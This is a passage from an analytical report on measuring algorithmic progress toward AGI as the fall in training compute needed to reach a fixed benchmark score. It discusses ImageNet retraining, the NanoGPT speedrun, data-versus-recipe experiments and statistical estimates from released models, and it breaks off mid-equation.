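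1. Forecasters want A_AGI, the factor by which better methods have reduced the training compute that AGI requires. It is a ratio of two amounts of training compute.
2. A_b, the same factor for a benchmark score, is also a ratio of two amounts of training compute. Researchers can observe it at several dates, and it multiplies directly with growth in hardware and spending.
3. No rival measure has all three of these properties.
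4. F_b and F_AGI fall by the same proportion over the same period.

If all four premises are true, A_b equals A_AGI and forecasters can use it in their calculations. But the first three would still be true if the benchmark were a level of skill at checkers. They show that A_b has the right form, and only premise 4, which I will call the equal-fall condition, connects A_b with AGI.

### Rival measures

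| Measure | Ratio of training compute? | Observable at several dates? | Multiplies with hardware and spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score gained at fixed compute | No | Yes | Only after conversion |
| Raw benchmark trend | No | Yes | No, it already includes both |
| Length of tasks completed | No | Yes | No, it already includes both |
| Price of a given capability | No | Yes | No, it already includes hardware |
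| Expert judgement | Yes, if experts give one | No | Yes |

The closest alternative is to measure how much scores improve at fixed compute. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. A forecaster can't work out from the difference in points alone how much compute the newer methods saved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models, and estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

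That conversion is sensitive to how steeply scores rise with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models on a single capability scale and assumes that capability rises by k units each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. A gain of 0.3 units a year at fixed compute then corresponds to cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.3/k) each year. The paper's estimates of k for three families of Meta's Llama models range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the yearly reduction could be anywhere from 12-fold, at the lowest k, to 4.5-fold, at the highest.

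The compute needed to gain one point on a benchmark depends on the starting score, so points are not a consistent unit of measurement. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained on less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 points.

Rescaling a benchmark also changes which gains look large. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) suggests that where reliability matters, researchers could count orders of magnitude of error reduction instead of percentage points. On that scale, going from 90% to 99% is the same improvement as going from 99% to 99.9%, although the first is a gain of 9 points and the second is a gain of 0.9. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score avoids having to choose between these scales. A score of at least 90% is the same as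 an error rate of at most 10%, so the model that reaches this threshold with the least compute is the same on either scale.

Amounts of compute are easier to compare, since twice as many FLOP take twice as long on the same chips running at the same speed. But FLOP measure the input to training, not capability. Even if F_b falls at a constant yearly rate, capability growth could be steady, speeding up or slowing down.

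Raw benchmark trends record the best score at each date, however much compute the model used. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the previous two years. Growth sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. But the trend reflects larger training runs as well as better methods. A forecaster who treated all of it as algorithmic progress and then added growth in compute would count the larger runs twice.

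Trends of this kind also end when models approach a perfect score. Hernandez and Brown point out that AI took 15 years to match people on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. But the compute needed to reach a fixed score can keep falling even after a benchmark has become too easy to distinguish the best models.

Thomas Larsen argues in a forum post that most people who use effective compute would do better to talk about benchmark scores directly. AI companies have used increases in effective compute to decide when to repeat their safety tests, and Larsen suggests they could instead repeat them whenever a model improves by 5% on some simple benchmark. This is sensible for scheduling tests, since the company only needs to notice that a model has become more capable. It is less useful for a forecaster who wants to know what a planned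 data centre ten times larger will make possible.

Time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, has a more natural unit than benchmark points, because an hour is twice as long as half an hour. According to METR, a time horizon that was stable across kinds of task would also help predict performance on untested tasks. However, time horizons grow with compute as well as with better methods. The post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* acknowledges that it cannot separate the two effects. It notes that Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks. A researcher could separate the effects by asking how much training compute a one-hour time horizon required in successive years, but this would be the compute-to-threshold method with time horizon as the benchmark.

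Companies care most about price, and it falls for several reasons at once. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, fell tenfold. In a public competition, the price of training to the same accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Better algorithms contributed to the price drop, but so did better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip's capacity. The formula for effective compute already has a term for FLOP per dollar, so a forecaster who put the price drop into the software term would count hardware improvements twice.

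The compute needed to run a trained model is separate from the compute needed to train it, but the two may fall at similar rates. In its 2020 summary of Hernandez and Brown's research, OpenAI reports that the compute needed to train a classifier as good as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, halved every 16 months, while the compute needed to run one halved every 15 months.

Experts can estimate A_AGI directly and in the right unit, which no benchmark can do. But surveying them every year would record changes in their opinions, and forecasters would still have no observations of F_AGI. Such estimates can also be poorly supported. For example, Anthropic estimated in its safety policy that post-training progress was threefold a year, but Epoch AI notes that the company called the figure informal and gave no reasoning for it.

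Premise 3 holds up fairly well against these five alternatives. Most of them must be converted into compute to threshold, and expert judgement is not an observation. But being the best available measure is a modest achievement if the equal-fall condition is false.

### The equal-fall condition

The condition holds if the ratio R stays constant, or in other words if

F_b(t)/F_b(t0) = F_AGI(t)/F_AGI(t0)

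Suppose that over four years F_b falls from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP, while the largest training run grows from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. Suppose also that AGI would have taken 10^30 FLOP at the start (these figures are illustrative). If the new methods reduce the compute needed for everything by the same factor, F_AGI also falls 100-fold, to 10^28 FLOP, and the largest run is just big enough to train AGI.

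Now suppose that general improvements account for only a factor of ten, and the other factor of ten comes from training data that closely resembles the benchmark's questions. F_b is still 10^20, but F_AGI is 10^29, so the largest run is ten times too small. A forecaster who looks only at the benchmark will calculate an effective compute of 10^30 base-year FLOP in both cases and conclude that developers can train AGI. In the second case, developers will need another 16 months if compute keeps growing and general methods keep improving at the same rates.

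Strict equality is more than forecasters need. If log A_AGI were always a known fraction λ of log A_b, they could correct for the difference with

A_AGI = A_b^λ

The equal-fall condition holds when λ is 1. Earlier forecasters' adjustments amount to choosing a lower value. Cotra's halving times for transformative AI, compared with the 16-month halving time measured on ImageNet, imply a λ between 0.38 and 0.67, and the staff poll for Epoch's Direct Approach forecast gave a median of 0.66. With λ in this range, if the compute needed to reach a benchmark score falls tenfold a year, the compute needed to train AGI falls between 2.4-fold and 4.6-fold a year.

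These values of λ are judgements that nobody can check without observing A_AGI. They illustrate how forecasters use the proxy argument in practice, measuring one rate and guessing how far the other differs from it. Forecasters rarely assume that the two rates are exactly equal.

### Dependence on the benchmark and the score

One difficulty is that A_b depends on b. OpenAI's 2020 summary lists the compute savings that Hernandez and Brown found for several tasks, and the yearly factors below follow from those savings. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches human ones.

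| Fixed level of performance | Fall in training compute | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy | 44-fold | 7 years | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy | 10-fold | 4.4 years | 1.7 |
| English to French, 34.8 BLEU | 61-fold | 3 years | 3.9 |
| English to French, 39.9 BLEU | 9-fold | 1 year | 9 |
| Go, level of AlphaGo Zero | 8-fold | 1 year | 8 |
| Dota 2, level of OpenAI Five | 5-fold | 3 months | 625 |

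The last figure is not a credible yearly rate. It comes from OpenAI training its system for the video game Dota 2 a second time, and the first version of a system often uses much more compute than it needs. Even without that figure, the yearly factors range from 1.7 to 9, and a forecaster has no clear reason to think that AGI is more like translation than like sorting photographs.

Small changes in the threshold matter too. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy about two thirds of the way through its training and gained another 0.3 points in the remaining third. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its developers had stopped at 78.8%, the saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Large changes matter more, as the halving times from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* showed. The paper's explanation is that old methods can reach an easy score with a moderate increase in compute, so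 the new methods appear to save little. To reach a hard score, the old methods may need an enormous amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement appears to come from algorithms.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, discusses these problems in the essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), and adds that the choice of metric matters as well as the choice of score. Perplexity fell fairly steadily over the years. The amount of text a model could take in at once grew slowly until about 2022, then dramatically after a technique called FlashAttention made longer texts practical. Measuring progress by one of these metrics would lead to quite different conclusions from measuring it by the other. The best models also have uneven abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on math benchmarks but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software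 progress*.

The usual reply is to average over many scores or benchmarks. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* fits a statistical model to results at all levels of accuracy and obtains a single rate of progress. Ho notes that this takes a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right. A capability index averages over benchmarks, but the estimate still depends on the capability level. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* directly compared models of similar capability, the yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold across levels, though each figure came from a dozen models or fewer.

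Averaging reduces the influence of an odd benchmark, but the average may still be the wrong quantity for AGI. Suppose AGI required two separately trained abilities, each initially needing 10^29 FLOP, and the compute needed fell tenfold a year for the first and twofold a year for the second. After two years, the first would need 10^27 FLOP and the second 2.5×10^28. The total would have fallen about 8-fold, but the geometric average of the two reductions is 20-fold. Nearly all of the remaining compute would be for the second ability. The problem is less severe if the abilities share most of their training, as they do in a large language model.

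### Progress aimed at the benchmark

Developers may also raise benchmark scores faster than they improve their models' other abilities, because they know which tests the public watches and can choose training data to suit those tests. A_b would then overstate progress towards AGI.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for this effect by comparing recent benchmarks on which a leading AI company had published a result with recent benchmarks on which none had. Models appeared more capable on the reported benchmarks, but only by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large, so the result is not statistically significant.

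This is some evidence against the worry that companies only get better at the tests they advertise. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because both groups of tests have clear questions and automatic scoring, and models could improve faster on them than on work that is harder to score. The Epoch AI newsletter post gives its author's personal guess that optimising for benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, since models do generalise to some extent.

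A fixed benchmark can also understate progress toward AGI. Few researchers try to reach an old benchmark score with as little compute as possible, while many try to give models abilities that no model has had. Some of their improvements do not improve the benchmark score. Larsen's example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This helps with many tasks but does not lower perplexity, so a measure based on perplexity does not capture it. If AGI depends heavily on such methods, F_AGI could be falling faster than F_b, and λ would be greater than 1.

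Both errors probably occur, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Using a wide range of benchmarks, including new ones that developers have not seen, reduces the first error, and including post-training in the measurement reduces the second.

### Two directions of comparison

Researchers can compare old and new methods by asking how little compute the new methods need to reach the old score, or how much compute the old methods would need to reach the new one. Ho notes that people often confuse these questions, although the answers may differ, especially over a long period.

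A made-up benchmark shows how large the difference can be. Suppose both methods score zero at 10^20 FLOP. The old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the new one gains 12.5. The best old model used 10^24 FLOP and scored 40, and the best new model used 10^26 FLOP and scored 75.

- The new method reaches 40 points with 10^23.2 FLOP. It needs 6.3 times less compute than the old one.
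- The old method reaches 75 points with 10^27.5 FLOP. It needs 32 times more compute than the new one.

The two answers differ because the new curve is steeper than the old one, so the saving grows with the size of the run. If the curves were parallel, the answers would be the same. If the old method could never score above 60, the second answer would be infinite, while the first would still be 6.3.

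Experiments with real language models show the same pattern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy level of pretraining loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Larsen points out that if the LSTM's curve flattened, switching to transformers could count as a million-fold gain in effective compute even if the difference in capability were small.

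METR raises a similar issue about the cost of running models. There is some evidence that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. If so, new models don't just make every score cheaper by the same factor, and a single factor can't describe the whole improvement.

Most measurements use the old model's score because that model already exists and training a new one to match it is cheap. Using the new model's score would mean scaling up an obsolete method, which may cost more than anyone is willing to pay. Hernandez and Brown suggest estimating that cost with scaling laws, but the estimate then depends on the old method's curve continuing in the same way far beyond any observed run.

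A fixed benchmark is the right choice for some purposes because it measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to repeat what some model has already done. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that this compute falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a government banned training runs above a certain size because a run of that size had produced a dangerous model, it would have to keep lowering the limit as others learned to build the same model with less compute.

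Forecasting AGI is a different problem because it concerns frontier progress, which is the contribution of better algorithms to abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI's summary suggests that the first model with a new ability usually represents more conceptual progress than later reductions in the compute needed for that ability. Before that model, the ability may have required an infeasible amount of compute, and a measurement that starts with the first successful model leaves out the drop from that amount to what the model used.

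The definition of A_AGI also requires the harder comparison, because F_AGI(t0) is the compute that old methods would need to reach a level of performance above anything yet achieved. Hernandez and Brown's definition of effective compute makes a similar comparison, since it scales up 2012 models. But they got their efficiency factor of 25 from the opposite comparison, by measuring how much less compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet. In the made-up example, if AGI corresponded to 100 points, the new method would need 10^28 FLOP and the old one 10^30. The relevant saving would be 100-fold, but a researcher who used the old score would have measured a 6.3-fold saving.

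One partial remedy is to raise the threshold every few years and multiply the savings from each period. OpenAI compares effective compute to money adjusted for inflation, and statisticians do something similar when they update the basket of goods they use to measure inflation. This method gives less weight to scores that became easy long ago. But it can't include scores higher than models have reached, so forecasters have to assume that the saving at the highest score reached also applies to AGI.

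## Experiments that retrain models to a fixed score

The most direct way to measure the fall in F_b is to retrain old and new models under the same conditions. Researchers choose a test and a score, train a model with each year's methods until it reaches that score, and count the FLOP used. Dividing the older count by the newer one gives A_b.

Surveys of published models don't allow the same control. A company that released a model in 2019 chose its size, training text and stopping point for its own purposes, and probably trained it well past the score that a later researcher wants to study. A model from 2025 differs in all these ways and was usually trained with far more compute, so researchers have to estimate statistically how much each change contributed. In an experiment, they can stop every run at the same score and replace one ingredient while keeping the rest, so any reduction in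 the compute needed is due to the replacement.

Researchers must pay for every run in these experiments, so most have kept to about 10^19 FLOP or less, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute in the largest runs of early 2026.

### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

The approach goes back to Hernandez and Brown, who retrained 15 image classifiers on ImageNet, mostly from open-source code, and got the figures for a sixteenth, EfficientNet-b0, from its developers. Their threshold was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, meaning the correct category was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of images. Their own copy of AlexNet reached this after 90 epochs, or passes through the 1.28 million training images. "AlexNet-level" therefore refers to the copy's accuracy rather than the 83.0% that AlexNet's creators reported, possibly using a different testing method.

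The compute for each model is a simple product. AlexNet performs about 0.77 billion operations to classify an image, and training takes three times as many because the model must also calculate corrections:

3 × (0.77×10^9) × (1.28×10^6) × 90 ≈ 2.7×10^17 FLOP

EfficientNet-b0 needs half as many operations per image as AlexNet and only 4 epochs, for a total of 6×10^15 FLOP, 44 times less than AlexNet. Each model below held the record for the least compute. The dates are from OpenAI's summary of the research.

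| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 2.7×10^17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 6.1×10^16 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 2.4×10^16 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 1.3×10^16 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 1.1×10^16 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
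| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 6.0×10^15 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet's saving per epoch is below 1 because it uses more compute per image than AlexNet, but it needs so many fewer epochs that it reaches AlexNet's accuracy with less compute overall. VGG-11 reaches a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute, 3.7×10^17 FLOP, to match AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 needed about twice as much as the older GoogLeNet. The designers of VGG-11 and ResNet-50 were aiming for high accuracy rather than trying to reach an older score with less compute.

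Cotra started from a 16-month halving time, which comes from this 44-fold saving over seven years. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period. Since the two gains multiply, training a classifier as good as AlexNet would have become nearly 500 times cheaper.

The figure of 44 depends partly on how the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves a model's parameters, changes during training. Standard practice was to cut the rate tenfold after 30 epochs, and with that schedule many of the newer models reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate gradually for every model except AlexNet, and the measured savings often rose by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet would probably have gained little, because the change helped early learning but made no meaningful difference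 to final accuracy. They describe the adjustment as minimal, but a factor of 2 to 4 equals 16 to 32 months of progress at the rate they measured.

They could not say exactly which ideas produced the saving either. Batch normalization, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range, had earlier cut the compute needed to match another classifier by a factor of 14. When they tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, the model did not learn at all. The saving from one method therefore depends on which other methods are present, and multiplying separately measured savings may not give the total. Some of the gain also came from choosing a suitable model size. Shrinking ResNet-50 to fit the modest target made it 2.1 times more efficient.

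On balance, Hernandez and Brown thought the factor of 44 was too low. They had not tuned the newer models to reach this particular score, and their copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial parameter values than the original. The count also leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems, and they argued that such new capabilities might represent a further 100-fold gain or more. On the other hand, the count excludes the compute used to find a design, which matters for EfficientNet because its developers used an automated search. ImageNet had also attracted heavy investment and shown obvious progress, and they thought the same techniques might reduce compute only slightly on other tasks, such as certain reasoning tasks.

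### The NanoGPT speedrun

For language models, the longest series of retraining experiments is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The programmer Andrej Karpathy set the starting point in May 2024, when his reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach that loss.

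*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the contest's rules. Contestants may not change the training or test text or use certain slow compiler settings. Because the loss varies by chance from run to run, they must also submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target. Anything else is allowed. The organisers waive the statistical test for changes that only affect engineering, and as a result they once accepted several records with an average loss of about 3.281, slightly above the target. They let those records stand because they suspected that a change of their own had raised the loss.

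| Date | Record time | Speed-up since May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | 9 | A faster way to process long texts |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | 15 | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
| October 2025 | 2.3 minutes | 19 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
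| March 2026 | 1.4 minutes | 31 | The 77th record |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 | Retrieved hints |

(An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into corrections to its parameters.)

METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to help classify the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by April 2026. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a setting or adapting a known method, sped up training about 21-fold and deeper ideas only about 1.5-fold, multiplying to the total of 31. Techniques that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and inventions 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, whereas a third of the later ones were inventions. The classification covers only ideas that worked, so it can't show how many failed attempts preceded each success.

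The contest's 31-fold speed-up in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, but that is misleading because the early contestants mostly caught up with research that others had published since 2019. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, therefore treats the contest as a summary of progress since the original GPT-2. A gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 is about 1.6-fold a year. METR reports that Parker Whitfill found a similar rate in a separate analysis.

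The record history offers a rough check. By January 2025 the contestants had done most of their catching up, and from then until March 2026 the record fell from 3.0 to 1.43 minutes, or about 1.9-fold a year. It fell unevenly, staying near three minutes until July 2025 and then dropping by a fifth by the autumn, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

Even a rate that excludes the catching up depends on how much work people put in. In a July 2026 study of AI agents, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated that each 1% improvement took around 16 hours of work. At that rate, the gains between January 2025 and March 2026 took about 1,200 hours, or seven months of full-time work for one person. The estimate is very uncertain, but a company with hundreds of researchers could put in far more work, so the contest's yearly rate is weak evidence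 of how fast such a company could make progress.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes a record from October 2026 that cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This sixfold gain exceeded all the others since the start of 2025 combined. This one idea raised the average speed-up over the seven years since 2019 from about 1.8-fold to 2.4-fold a year.

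The hints may help a large model less, because it is trained on enough text to learn many common sequences without them. The contest can't show whether this is true, because a very small model can reach its target loss.

### Savings in FLOP and savings in time

The contest measures seconds, whereas F_b counts operations. The two are related by

training time = C / (peak speed × utilisation)

Here C is training compute, peak speed is the most operations per second the chips can perform, and utilisation is the share of that speed the program achieves. If engineers raise utilisation from 25% to 50%, training takes half as long but C stays the same. Using less precise numbers can also shorten training without reducing FLOP, because chips process them faster. In the formula for effective compute, both savings count as gains in FLOP per dollar, not in software.

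For the speedrun, the difference was small. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that savings unrelated to FLOP contributed only about 1.1-fold between 2024 and 2026. The contest's own figures give a similar result. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest page from February 2025, shows that the time had fallen 15-fold, from 45 minutes to 3, while the number of training tokens had fallen 13.7-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. For a model of constant size, compute is proportional to tokens, which leaves a factor of 1.1 for everything else.

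But Karpathy's program was already well engineered in 2024. To cover earlier years, Gundlach compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 Karpathy paid to reproduce it in 2024. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 10 and fewer FLOP a factor of about 3, which would leave a factor of roughly 2.25 for better use of the chips. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the effect of better chip use might be negligible or fairly large.

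Whitfill's analysis suggests a larger number. METR reports that he estimates a total speed-up of 707-fold since 2019 on the same hardware. If FLOP efficiency improved 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year for seven years, it would account for a factor of 27 to 41, leaving a factor of about 20 for faster execution. So the two analysts disagree widely about engineering but roughly agree about FLOP efficiency, which is the only one of the two that matters for estimating F_b.

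One version of the contest removes engineering from the score by counting training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the initial parameter values and some settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents carried out about 10,000 runs over two weeks and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Steps are also an imperfect measure of compute, because an optimizer can need fewer steps by doing more work in each.

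### Separating data from model design

The speedrun keeps the training text fixed, so it leaves out improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured improvements in both data and model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public data set and a published recipe, which includes the architecture, optimizer and training settings. They trained models with different combinations of these, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10^19 FLOP. A survey of released models could hardly separate the effects of recipes and data, because developers normally use a recent recipe with recent data.

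The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open language model. The data sets begin with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 they include UltraFineWeb, which draws on much more of the web and was filtered with far more sophisticated methods, such as training a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

Patel and Han used scores on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. They could not use pretraining loss because a model usually predicts text best when that text resembles its training data, so any test text would have favoured some data sets over others. OLMES scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce the noise.

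At 10^19 FLOP, they found that better data had improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold since 2019 and better model recipes 3.7-fold. They describe the gain from data as 3.24 times larger, which is the ratio of these two figures. Because the gains multiply, a comparison of logarithms is fairer. Data contributed 1.08 orders of magnitude and recipes 0.57, so data accounts for about two thirds of the progress. If the two gains are independent, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. (That it equals the ImageNet figure is a coincidence.)

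The experiment also tested whether the gains are independent. Suppose each recipe m adds a fixed number of points to the score and each data set d adds another:

score = baseline + a_m + b_d

This formula explains 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. The other 12% is a mixture of noise and interaction between recipes and data, so a better data set mostly helps old and new recipes alike. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute savings, so the two factors can be combined into one.

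Gundlach reached a similar figure for data by a much less direct method. Karpathy's small model used about a tenth as many training tokens to match the original GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. Gundlach attributes much of that reduction to wasteful training in 2019, when OpenAI trained on a small data set many times over, and puts the improvement in text quality alone at 2- to 4-fold.

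Repetition probably explains less of Patel and Han's result. For example, a model with 300 million parameters would use 10^19 FLOP to train on 5.6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repeats. But the newer data may help partly because it resembles the test questions, which is also a weakness of Gundlach's figure.

The two studies differ more on the gains from model design. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain over six years is about 1.24-fold a year, compared with 1.6-fold a year for the speedrun. One likely reason is that speedrun contestants tune everything for one small model and one target, whereas the recipes in Patel and Han's experiment come from models designed for general use, often at much larger sizes.

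Patel and Han themselves doubt that the division between data and recipes holds for large models. They argue that much research on model design has aimed to make large runs possible. As runs grow, training can become unstable, chips run out of memory, and moving data between them becomes too slow. A technique that solves such a problem may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP, where the problem doesn't arise, so the experiment doesn't count it as progress even if a run a million times larger would be impossible without it.

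Better data may also matter less at large scale. Low-quality text harms a small model because it has little capacity to spare, while a large model may be able to absorb such text and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it many times, which works less well than using a larger, less filtered collection. This shortage is more serious for leading models. Companies train them on far more text than would minimise training compute, up to 100 times more by Patel and Han's account, because a smaller model that has seen more text is cheaper to run.

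Neither argument establishes how large the two gains are at the frontier, but they imply that data's share there is probably smaller than two thirds. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data, which AI companies generate with models. Companies use it widely, and it could relieve the shortage.

### From small runs to large ones

In January 2025 the speedrun's organiser, Keller Jordan, applied its methods to a larger model, with 350 million parameters, and cut the training time from 5.8 hours to 29 minutes in one step. That 12-fold gain is close to the 15-fold gain that contestants had made on the small model by then.

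In an earlier test with 1.5 billion parameters, the methods of mid-October 2024 matched the HellaSwag score of the same-sized GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program, according to Jordan and colleagues. That is a 2.5-fold saving, while the small model's record had improved about 3.5-fold by then. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most but not all of the benefit carried over to the larger model. Jordan expected some of the benefit to be lost at scale, and named "softcapping", which limits the size of a model's raw output scores, as a method unlikely to work there.

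AI developers face the same question whenever they decide what to put into an expensive run. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a common answer, which is to test each change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. For each size, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines compute efficiency as the compute that the old method would need to reach the new method's loss, divided by the compute that the new method used. If the old method's loss follows the scaling law L = c + k/C^s, with c, k and s fitted to earlier runs, then

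compute efficiency = (k/(L − c))^(1/s) / C

where L is the new method's loss and C is its compute. Small improvements in loss correspond to large savings. With the constants from Epoch AI's Direct Approach, 1/s is about 6.5, so a method that reduces L − c by 5% at the same compute has an efficiency of about 1.4.

Beam's developers accept a change only if it saves compute reliably across the ladder and harms neither stability nor benchmark results. They also train the small models on a reduced data set, so that those models repeat text as the final model will. Otherwise, a small data set of excellent text would look better in the tests than in the final run, where the model would see it many times. This addresses one of Patel and Han's worries about filtered data, but only for the run the developers are planning.

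Results from a ladder still have to be extrapolated beyond its largest model, and small errors in the trend accumulate. If a method's saving shrank by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute, a 5-fold saving at 10^19 FLOP would almost disappear by 10^26 FLOP. If it grew by a fifth each time, it would become 18-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with models of different sizes suggest that such trends exist for a few important methods.

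Researchers can at least extrapolate loss, because it improves smoothly with compute even in tiny models. Many other tests give no signal in small models. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, most models do little better than guessing below about 10^24 FLOP, so an experiment at 10^19 FLOP could not detect an improvement from a 2025 method. Testing old and new methods on those questions would take runs about 100,000 times larger than Patel and Han's largest.

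## Statistical estimates from models already released

Retraining experiments are expensive, so researchers keep them small. AI companies have already paid for much larger training runs, and the test scores, release dates and approximate training compute of many of the resulting models are public. Researchers can use these records to estimate how fast F_b has fallen without training any models themselves.

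Suppose that a model's score S depends on its training compute C and its release date t, in years, according to

S = k ln C + h t + constant

Here k is the number of points gained by raising ln C by one, and h is the number gained from a year of better methods at the same compute. Researchers look for the values of k and h that best fit the recorded models. After a year of better methods, a developer can match the old score with ln C lower by h/k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(h/k) a year. If k and h are both 5 points, the factor is 2.7. If k is actually 3 points and h is still 5, the factor is 5.3, so an error in k can distort the estimated rate as much as an error in h.

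The fit works best when some large models use old methods and some small models use new ones. But developers tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the contributions of each.

### Early estimates for images and text

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* introduced this approach in 2022. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a scaling law with a time term to about a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 9 months, a 2.5-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months includes the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had found by retraining. Summarizing the results, Epoch AI attributed about 45% of progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

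Calculating such percentages requires a rule for dividing credit, because each improvement reduces the gain from the others. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each improvement's contribution over all the orders in which the improvements could have arrived. Suppose perplexity fell from 100 to 20, and that better algorithms alone would have lowered it to 70 and more compute alone to 40. Algorithms contribute 30 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, for an average of 25. Compute contributes 60 or 50, for an average of 55. Algorithms therefore get 31% of the credit for the 80-point drop, and compute gets 69%.

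Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2024. They gathered about 400 models from more than 200 papers, and 231 of these, from 2012 to 2023, came with enough information to use. The score was perplexity on one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law L = E + p/N^α + q/D^β and added two terms for time (with some constants renamed here):

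L = E + (p/N^α) × e^(−u(Y−Y0)) + (q/D^β) × e^(−v(Y−Y0))

- L is the loss on the test text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before.
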